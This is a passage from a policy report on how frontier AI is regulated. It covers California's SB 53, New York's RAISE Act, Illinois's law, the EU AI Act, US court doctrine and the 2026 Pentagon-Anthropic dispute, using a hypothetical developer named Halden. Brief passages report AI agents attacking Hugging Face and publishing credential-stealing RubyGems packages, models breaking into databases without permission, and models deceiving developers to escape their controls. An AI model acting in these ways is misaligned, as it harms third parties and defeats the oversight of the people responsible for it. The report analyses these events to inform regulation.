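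### What the three state laws require

The laws share most of their wording, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a company's frontier AI framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must follow its framework. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

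None of the laws specifies how safe a model must be. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 makes developers explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If Halden's framework rules out releasing any model that scores above 10 percent on the pathogen test, Halden can release H4, which scored 6 percent. If the limit were 5 percent, releasing H4 would be illegal. But Halden sets the limit, and could raise it to 50 percent as long as it published the change and a justification within thirty days. A company can therefore lower its risk of a violation by promising little, and the main deterrent is the embarrassment of publishing a weak framework.

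| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
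| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These laws don't provide for laboratory inspections, so officials depend heavily on what employees tell them. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. In a California lawsuit, an employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. These protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical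 safety incidents, so an engineer outside that group who noticed a problem with H4 would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

Illinois is the only one of the three that requires audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and show it the unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, and the company publishes a redacted copy of the report within thirty days. As in Ball's restated plan, the audit checks Halden only against its own promises, and Halden chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids the two from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the result, but Halden could still hire a different auditor the next year.

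New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

### Who can enforce them

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only against a large developer. An attorney general with a grudge against Halden would need to find a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a broken promise, and then persuade a judge. None of the laws lets an official order Halden to delay H4, improve its filters or rewrite its framework. The fines are also small, since one million dollars is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest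 company that could be fined.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts, and paying a share of the state's costs. Neither statute gives officials grounds for rejecting a statement, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. Altman had mentioned registration to the Senate in 2023 as an alternative to licensing. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day.

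New York gives its officials the most discretion. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that contained the rewritten RAISE Act, allows the new office to make rules and to consider requiring further reports or publications. An unfriendly office could demand excessive paperwork from Halden, though it could not keep H4 off the market. A later bill by the same sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, would also require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). Halden could then no longer choose 50 percent, but officials would decide what "unreasonable" means. The bill went to a committee in May 2026.

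### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, reviews SB 53 a year after it passed. It presents the law as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad rules by acting too early or leave the public exposed by waiting. SB 53 therefore relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and on public bodies to check what they say. During the year, some previously hypothetical risks were documented, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

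The report is mainly a guide to carrying out the law and treats some basic choices as still open, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs better evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research. There is little public evidence yet about whether SB 53 has made any company more careful. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

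The incidents of 2026 did expose a gap in SB 53. OpenAI told European regulators about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), but SB 53 may well not have required a report to California. Developers must report a stolen model or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, and other harm only if it is catastrophic in scale. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is hard for a company to judge. The reporting duty also covers only models above the computing threshold, and public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack was above it. Halden would not have to report the hospital break-in, since nobody was hurt and the $40 million loss is far below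 $1 billion.

When an incident qualifies, the developer need only give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a short description. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation, so officials have few ways to verify what developers report. The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or an escape from the developer's controls, whether or not they cause harm. Its proposal would also let the office add kinds of incident by regulation and compel records and testimony. These changes would give officials more discretion, but only over information, where mistakes and grudges do less damage than they would if officials could block releases. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also wants the law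 to require developers to monitor models for such incidents during training and testing.

Governor Newsom wants to go beyond disclosure. SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, a requirement critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. After the summer's incidents, Newsom asked state agencies to reconsider the requirement, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September. The resulting recommendations came out in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names Gillian Hadfield among the four outside experts who advised on them.

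The state would set baseline safety standards, and licensed private verifiers would turn them into tests. The state could also order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state might assign evaluations to verifiers itself. It quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests models, who told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

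The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to design new AI. Such a cap would be harder to limit than a shutdown order, because it would rest on a forecast about research and might have no obvious end. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature enacts them.

### The European Union's duties and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, secure it against theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025.

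The EU's requirements are broad principles, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with companies and other interested groups, and the Commission approved it. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI signed, but Meta refused in 2025. The Commission has said that it will mostly check whether signatories follow the code and that they can expect "increased trust". Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

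What companies must report depends heavily on how the Act is interpreted. The Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, which seems to mean physical property. On that reading, OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds companies or courts. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and the Institute for Law & AI suspects that legal uncertainty was part of the reason.

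Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

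Halden could therefore release H4 in Europe without permission and later lose access to the market. The Commission has a lot of discretion for one institution, because it approves the code, interprets the law, judges compliance and imposes the penalty. But it must give reasons, and Halden could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

### Technical standards and the Meroni doctrine

The code is meant to be temporary. Under the Act, the Commission is to ask European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards. Both are private associations of national standards organizations. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one of these standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

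The standards have come slowly. The Commission's 2023 request covered high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, not frontier models. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, dealt with quality management. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties that depended on the missing standards. In the second half of 2026, the Institute for Law & AI still described the code and guidelines as the most authoritative reading of the rules for frontier models, short of a court ruling.

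EU law also limits the powers the Commission can delegate to such bodies. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested a bill from the scheme. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict review against objective criteria. Delegating wide discretion would transfer responsibility for policy to people whom the treaty had not chosen. The private bodies also had to follow rules that bound the High Authority, such as the duty to give reasons for decisions.

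The Court has since applied this Meroni doctrine more flexibly to public agencies. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling in emergencies, because legislation set conditions for the ban and limited how long it could last. By the same logic, the EU could probably let a private laboratory measure H4's score against a fixed limit. It would have more trouble letting the laboratory decide how much risk of a biological attack Europeans should accept. The expert group in Hadfield and Clark's later proposal would define "high confidence" for itself, so the doctrine might rule it out if the group were private.

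Lawyers disagree about how far the doctrine applies to standards, which companies are formally free to ignore. The Court ruled in 2016 that standards written at the Commission's request are nevertheless part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the Commission was wrong to refuse free access to four of these standards, which partly addresses Hadfield and Clark's complaint about having to pay to read the rules.

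### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that the most promising realistic way to govern AI is through voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups write together in open organizations. Their ideal regulator would be expert, fast, cheap and democratically accountable, but these qualities conflict, since democratic procedures take time and the best-informed people often have a stake in the result. They therefore compare standards with actual government regulation rather than with this ideal.

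They think standards have several advantages. Engineers who work on a technology can help write its rules and revise them without waiting for a legislature. Competing standards let companies try several approaches and keep the best. A standard can also apply in many countries, whereas California's attorney general has limited power abroad. Standards already govern much of the internet, mobile networks and encryption. Under this approach, the secretary would have nothing to refuse, because no official would decide whether Halden complied.

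The internet is an imperfect precedent. A phone that doesn't follow the network's standard cannot make calls, so its manufacturer has a strong reason to comply. Halden gains no such benefit from testing H4 for pathogens the same way its competitors do, and it saves money by skipping the test. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that voluntary standards can lead to a race to the bottom. The European delays also weaken the argument about speed, at least for standards that governments request, since experts finished the code of practice in under a year.

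Industry capture is the other weakness they concede. Only a few companies have built frontier models, and most advocacy groups cannot afford to send engineers to committee meetings for years. Experts also move between industry and policy work. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they are not evidence of bias.

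Mueller and Yoo think careful design and government support can manage these problems. Governments could pay for outsiders to take part, or give a standard force by requiring audits against it. But the second remedy works against the first. Halden has little reason to control the committee while the standard is voluntary and it can ignore it, but a legal requirement would give every developer a reason to fill the committee with its own engineers.

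## What courts and legislatures can restrain, 2024 to 2026

A federal law regulating frontier AI would have to survive constitutional challenges. Between 2024 and 2026, the Supreme Court changed several of the rules that courts would apply to such challenges, in cases about fishing boats, phone companies and a consumer protection agency. Some rulings would help Halden against a hostile official, but the most important one gives the president more control over any federal AI regulator.

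### Unclear statutes

From 1984 to 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable, a practice known as Chevron deference. Herring fishing companies challenged it in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. A federal agency had made them pay up to $710 a day for the observers it required on their boats, although the statute did not say who should pay in their fishery. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view.

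Suppose Congress required a license to "deploy" a frontier model, and Halden were using H5 only in its own laboratory. The agency might announce that internal use counts as deployment. Before 2024 a judge would have asked whether that reading was reasonable, but now the judge would look for the best reading, and the agency might lose. This protects Halden from officials who keep broadening a law's meaning, but it also makes an old law harder to apply to an unforeseen danger. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used a future AI law as her example of a statute that was bound to have gaps, and doubted that Congress would want judges to fill them.

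Congress can still expressly grant discretion. If a statute tells an agency to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", judges give the agency's decisions only the usual limited review. They also still defer to agencies on questions of fact. A secretary with express power to decide whether there is "sufficiently high confidence" that a model is safe would therefore have almost as much freedom as before Loper Bright.

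### Fines and juries

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to try some fraud cases before its own judges. In one of them, it fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in SEC v. Jarkesy that he had a right to a jury, because the case resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit and the SEC sought a penalty meant to punish him.

Phone companies then tried to extend the ruling. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. Two appeals courts disagreed about whether it could impose such fines without a jury trial, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the FCC, 8 to 1. The justices treated the fines as statements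 of the FCC's views that did not require immediate payment, Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reported. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue, and the company can have a new trial before a jury.

An AI agency with the same procedure could announce a fine against Halden but could not force it to pay until a jury agreed. The right to a jury is strongest against fines, which are the sanction a rich developer fears least. Neither case would help Halden much if the agency refused to license H4, because a refusal is not a fine.

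### Delegation to an agency

Congress may let an agency make policy if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is lenient, and opponents of regulation hoped the Supreme Court would tighten it in FCC v. Consumers' Research. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The FCC decides how much phone companies must pay into the fund, using estimates from the private nonprofit that runs it, and the statute sets no numerical limit. In June 2025 the Court upheld the arrangement 6 to 3. It found that the statute gives the FCC enough guidance by describing what the fund should pay for, and that the nonprofit only advises the FCC, which makes the decision.

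A year later the justices passed up another chance to revise the test when they declined to hear a case about refrigerants, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. In *Congress Can't Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes*, the Cato Institute has asked them to be stricter at least where an agency's rules create crimes. For now, Congress could probably tell an AI agency to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risks and let it decide the rest. The European Union's Meroni doctrine looks more demanding. US courts are unlikely to require a narrow statute, so anyone who wants a US agency to have little discretion has to persuade Congress to write one.

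### Private regulators under public control

Courts are stricter when the power goes to a private body. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that, under the private nondelegation doctrine, a public agency must keep final authority to approve, reject or change what the private body does. The main recent test involved the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that regulates US brokers.

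In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the broker Alpine Securities to repay customers more than $2.3 million and stop overcharging them. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA later accused Alpine of violating the order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. A broker generally cannot trade without belonging to FINRA, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), two of the three judges ruled that Alpine would probably win its challenge to being expelled before SEC review, and that FINRA could not expel it until that review was done. The third judge would have stopped FINRA's enforcement altogether.

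FINRA changed its rules to match. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. In April 2026 District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the suit because the SEC can review or change almost anything FINRA does. Alpine planned to appeal. In Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, a lawyer for brokers in similar cases called this review "symbolic at best", since the SEC works from a record FINRA compiled.

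A verification organization could therefore test H4 and criticize Halden. But if losing its certificate would put Halden out of business, a public agency would probably need the power to review the decision before it took effect. The agency would need enough experts to do more than read the verifier's file, and a dangerous model might stay in use during the review.

Federal appeals courts have split over the private regulation of horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. After a court objected, Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) power to change the rules. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit accepted the rulemaking but struck down the enforcement provisions, because they let the authority search, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue without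 the FTC's permission. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same provisions in December 2025, finding that the FTC's power over the rules and its review of penalties provided enough oversight.

Late in 2026 the Supreme Court was considering whether to take the horse racing case. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* urges the Court to rule also that directors of such bodies are officers of the United States, whom only the president, a department head or a court may appoint. Clark and Hadfield's private regulators could fine their clients and revoke their permission to operate. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, they would need an agency's approval to do either. If Cato's argument won, the government might also have to choose their directors. A verifier that only publishes an opinion would face less legal risk in either case.

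### An independent AI commission

The United States has traditionally protected companies from a vindictive president by using commissions whose members serve long terms and can keep their jobs when they displease him. Congress set up the FTC this way in 1914. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the president could fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

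In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, that an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them for the government. The president must therefore be able to fire anyone who leads such an agency. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on to create dozens of commissions. The majority argued that voters can hold a president responsible for an agency's mistakes only if the president controls it, and that commissions shielded from the president tend to become more obedient to Congress. The dissenters objected that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

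So Congress probably cannot create an independent federal commission to license frontier models. If three of five commissioners voted to release H4, the president could replace them. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook in her job as a Federal Reserve governor while she fights her removal. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reads that case as upholding the governors' protection from removal. The law firm Bracewell, in *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions*, reads it as only suggesting that the Federal Reserve may be exempt. Either way, the exception rests on the history of the first national banks, which an AI commission does not share.

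According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can still require Senate approval of commissioners, a minimum number of members present, a supermajority vote, or particular procedures before the agency acts. A supermajority rule would protect Halden better if four of five commissioners had to agree to block a model, because a deadlock would leave H4 on the market. If four had to agree to license a model, a president could keep H4 off the market by leaving two seats empty.

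An independent body could also survive if it had less power. The Court accepted that some offices carry no executive power, and cited Buckley v. Valeo (1976) on bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. Such a commission could study H4 and publish its findings but could not stop H4's release. Buckley also bars Congress from appointing members of a body that enforces the law, which is a problem for the federal version of Ball's commission because Congress would have filled some of its seats. Slaughter does not govern state agencies, because it concerns the federal executive.

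Using private verifiers does not avoid the ruling. Judge Howell held that the president has no constitutional power to supervise FINRA because it is private. But FINRA is lawful largely because the SEC supervises it, and after Slaughter the president can probably fire the SEC's commissioners. A private AI regulator would likewise answer to an agency that answers to the president. This would add a step, and perhaps some public embarrassment, before a president with a grudge against Halden could interfere with its license.

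### Threats without a formal order

Officials can also hurt a company by threatening its business partners. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. According to the NRA, she told executives at the Lloyd's insurance market that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in NRA v. Vullo that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. Officials may criticize a group's views, but may not threaten its business partners to punish or suppress those views. In 2025 an appeals court nevertheless held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

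The same department now houses the office that receives AI incident reports under New York's RAISE Act. If its head threatened to investigate Halden's cloud provider unless it dropped Halden, and did so because of the television interviews, Halden could sue. Halden would have difficulty proving that motive, because a careful official would talk only about hacking.

The Cato Institute sees a similar threat in Washington, where Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato argues that companies then sign nominally voluntary agreements under pressure, and cannot go to court because officials need not give reasons. That is a little too pessimistic, since Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Defense Department in March 2026. But the main export control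 statute exempts decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review, so a company has to rely mostly on constitutional claims or argue that officials went beyond the statute altogether.

### Whether a model is speech

Cato also argues that developing, releasing and using AI all involve expression that the First Amendment protects. It fears that a president could call a model dangerous when the real complaint is that its answers are "too woke". The First Amendment argument has some precedent. A federal appeals court ruling on a law professor's challenge to export controls held in 2000 that encryption source code was protected speech. LawAI notes in a primer for legislators that courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because they might deter parody and satire.

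The opposing view is that H4 is a machine. Programmers read source code to learn from one another, but nobody reads a model's weights that way, and nobody at Halden chose the words of a particular answer. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if output is speech, a rule about how well a model breaks into networks seems to target what the model does, not the ideas it expresses. The pathogen test is a less clear case because it measures the content of H4's answers.

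The government could still regulate a model that courts classified as speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app burdened speech, but upheld it because it was meant to keep users' data away from China. A judge who thought a rule targeted content would require more, usually a compelling reason and the narrowest workable restriction. Preventing biological attacks is about as compelling a reason as a government can have, so the dispute would probably be over whether the restriction was narrow enough.

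Prior approval would be the hardest to defend in court. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and must prove that the First Amendment does not protect it. Other cases forbid licensing speech without definite criteria. If judges applied these rules to models, the secretary's one-line letter would be unlawful. Any law that makes Halden prove its model safe might be unlawful too, although placing that burden on the developer is one of the main attractions of licensing.

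Courts seem unlikely to treat the weights of a frontier model exactly like a film. Halden would have a stronger argument if the secretary refused H4 because of the interviews. The chief executive's criticism of the president is protected speech whether or not H4 is, and the government cannot legally punish a company for it.

### Consent from Congress

The checks described so far apply to how government treats AI developers. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a check on how government uses their models. O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, shares the worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an illegal order. He argues that the design of an AI system able to do a whole department's work would matter at least as much as who heads the department, a choice the Senate has to confirm.

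Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. AI would be illegal in these areas by default. To use it, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the system, its safeguards, test results, permitted users and permitted changes. Congress could negotiate the details and pass an ordinary law allowing that system. The law could expire after a set time, or become void if officials ignored a safeguard. Congress would approve narrow AI tools and all testing and development in advance, so that agencies could develop systems to propose. Federal employees who knowingly broke the ban, and companies that knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

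O'Keefe argues that AI systems should be judged one at a time because nobody can write rules for every design choice. A law can ban particular uses but cannot easily define good character, which senators already try to judge when they question a nominee.

O'Keefe's plan gets much of its strength from its default, which keeps the ban in place if Congress deadlocks. Since a 1983 decision, Congress has been able to cancel an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Under the plan, the president would need a new law instead. The secretary might still pressure Halden for a version of H4 that selects people for prosecution, but officials could not legally use it unless Congress voted to allow it. The plan is weakest on enforcement, because the Justice Department would have to prosecute the president's own officials, and the president could pardon them.

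O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that the plan could leave the government unable to adopt useful technology. In response, he proposes a new congressional office with its own AI experts, divided into majority, minority and nonpartisan staff. The office would help members understand a proposal, but would do little to stop a party from rejecting or approving everything the president wants.

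### The right to compute

Montana took a different approach in April 2025, when Governor Greg Gianforte signed its Right to Compute Act. The law protects private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. If a state or local restriction infringes on the rights to property or free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Courts apply a similar test to restrictions on the content of speech, but under the act Halden would not first have to persuade a judge that H4 is speech. The act also requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

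If Halden trained its models in Montana, an official's refusal to give it permission because of the television interviews would certainly fail the test. A ban on releasing models with a very high pathogen score would probably pass. A rule requiring permission for every training run above 10^26 operations might fail, since it would also stop harmless models, and the state would have to show why testing models after training was not enough. An emergency order might fail if officials had only early signs of danger, because "demonstrably" requires evidence that may not exist until something has gone wrong.

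The act moves discretion from officials to judges, who would have to decide how much risk justifies a restriction. If a later Montana law made unlicensed training illegal, the state could argue that the act's wording no longer protected such training because it was not a lawful purpose. A later legislature could also repeal the act or make an exception to it. The act cannot limit federal officials, so it would not have affected the federal restrictions of 2026.

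### Speed and secret evidence

Final judgments usually come too late for a company that releases a new model every few months. Alpine sued in October 2022 and was preparing another appeal in 2026. The Supreme Court ruled on Vullo's threats six years after she made them. Temporary orders matter more. The Supreme Court kept Slaughter out of office while it considered her case, whereas Cook remained in office during hers.

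Courts can rule quickly when they have to. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman within eight weeks of his seizure of the steel mills, and it decided the TikTok case a week after hearing arguments. Congress had sped up the TikTok case by sending challenges to the law straight to an appeals court, and an AI statute could do the same. But a fast ruling may still change little. After the TikTok decision, President Trump declined for months to enforce the law.

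The administration has asked the Supreme Court whether judges may cancel an agency's rule for everyone or only for the people who sued, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If judges could cancel a rule only for the people who sued, every developer might have to bring its own case against an unlawful AI rule, which OpenAI could afford more easily than a startup.

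Secret evidence is harder for courts to handle. The secretary might say that classified tests show H4 can break into military networks. A judge can read such evidence in private, but has no engineers to check it and will usually defer to the government's predictions about national security. Halden's lawyers may never see it. In the TikTok case the Supreme Court did not consider the government's classified evidence, and Justice Neil Gorsuch said he was pleased, because TikTok's lawyers had been unable to answer it. The public evidence was enough to decide that case, but it might not be enough in a case about a model's most dangerous abilities. A statute could let the judge appoint a technical expert with a security clearance and give lawyers with clearances access to the test results.

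A security clearance covers only some classified information. The law professor Ashley Deeks pointed out on a Lawfare podcast that a government lawyer cleared for nuclear secrets is not automatically cleared for counterterrorism operations. Staff in O'Keefe's congressional office would have clearances and secure computers, but the executive branch would still control much of what they could see.

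Congress also has difficulty ending a restriction once it is in force. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and neither chamber reached the two-thirds majority needed to override him. An order restricting H4 could likewise stay in force against the wishes of Congress, unless the statute authorizing it made it expire.

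## US restrictions on AI models without a dedicated law, February to August 2026

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI when the executive branch began restricting frontier developers in February 2026. Over the next six months, officials relied on procurement law, export control law and, in one case, a simple request.

### A contract dispute with the Pentagon

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, on terms that prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not think Claude was safe for either purpose. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.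 If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Or he might declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused publicly. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, calling it a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under that rule, a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could no longer have been a defense contractor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a statute that day. Hegseth's letters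 of March 3 cited two, both of which let the department exclude risky suppliers from its systems. The department had never before applied the label to an American company.

Judge Rita Lin issued the injunction on March 26. She accepted that the department could stop using Claude whenever it liked, but thought the wider measures were designed to punish Anthropic for criticizing the government in the press. She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Anthropic also received no notice or chance to respond, and the department skipped safeguards that Congress required, such as considering less intrusive measures.

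Lin's final ruling on August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), also examined the government's evidence. The evidence was mainly a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after two of the three measures were already in force. The government first argued that Anthropic might have a back door into military systems. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and said instead that it did not trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately after calling it a security risk.

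### A different result under the second statute

Anthropic had to challenge the second statute separately, in the D.C. Circuit, where it lost 2–1 on September 25. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in Lin's case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the second covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives.

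The Pentagon's position was strongest in this case. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Claude had refused some government users' requests, and a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether the model would behave as expected. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) had criticized Lin for giving too little weight to this uncertainty. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

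Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the statute for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Her worry seems justified, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If Halden trained H4 to refuse to help with cyberattacks, a secretary could call that manipulation too.

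The two rulings leave the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September decision does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

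### Executive Order 14409

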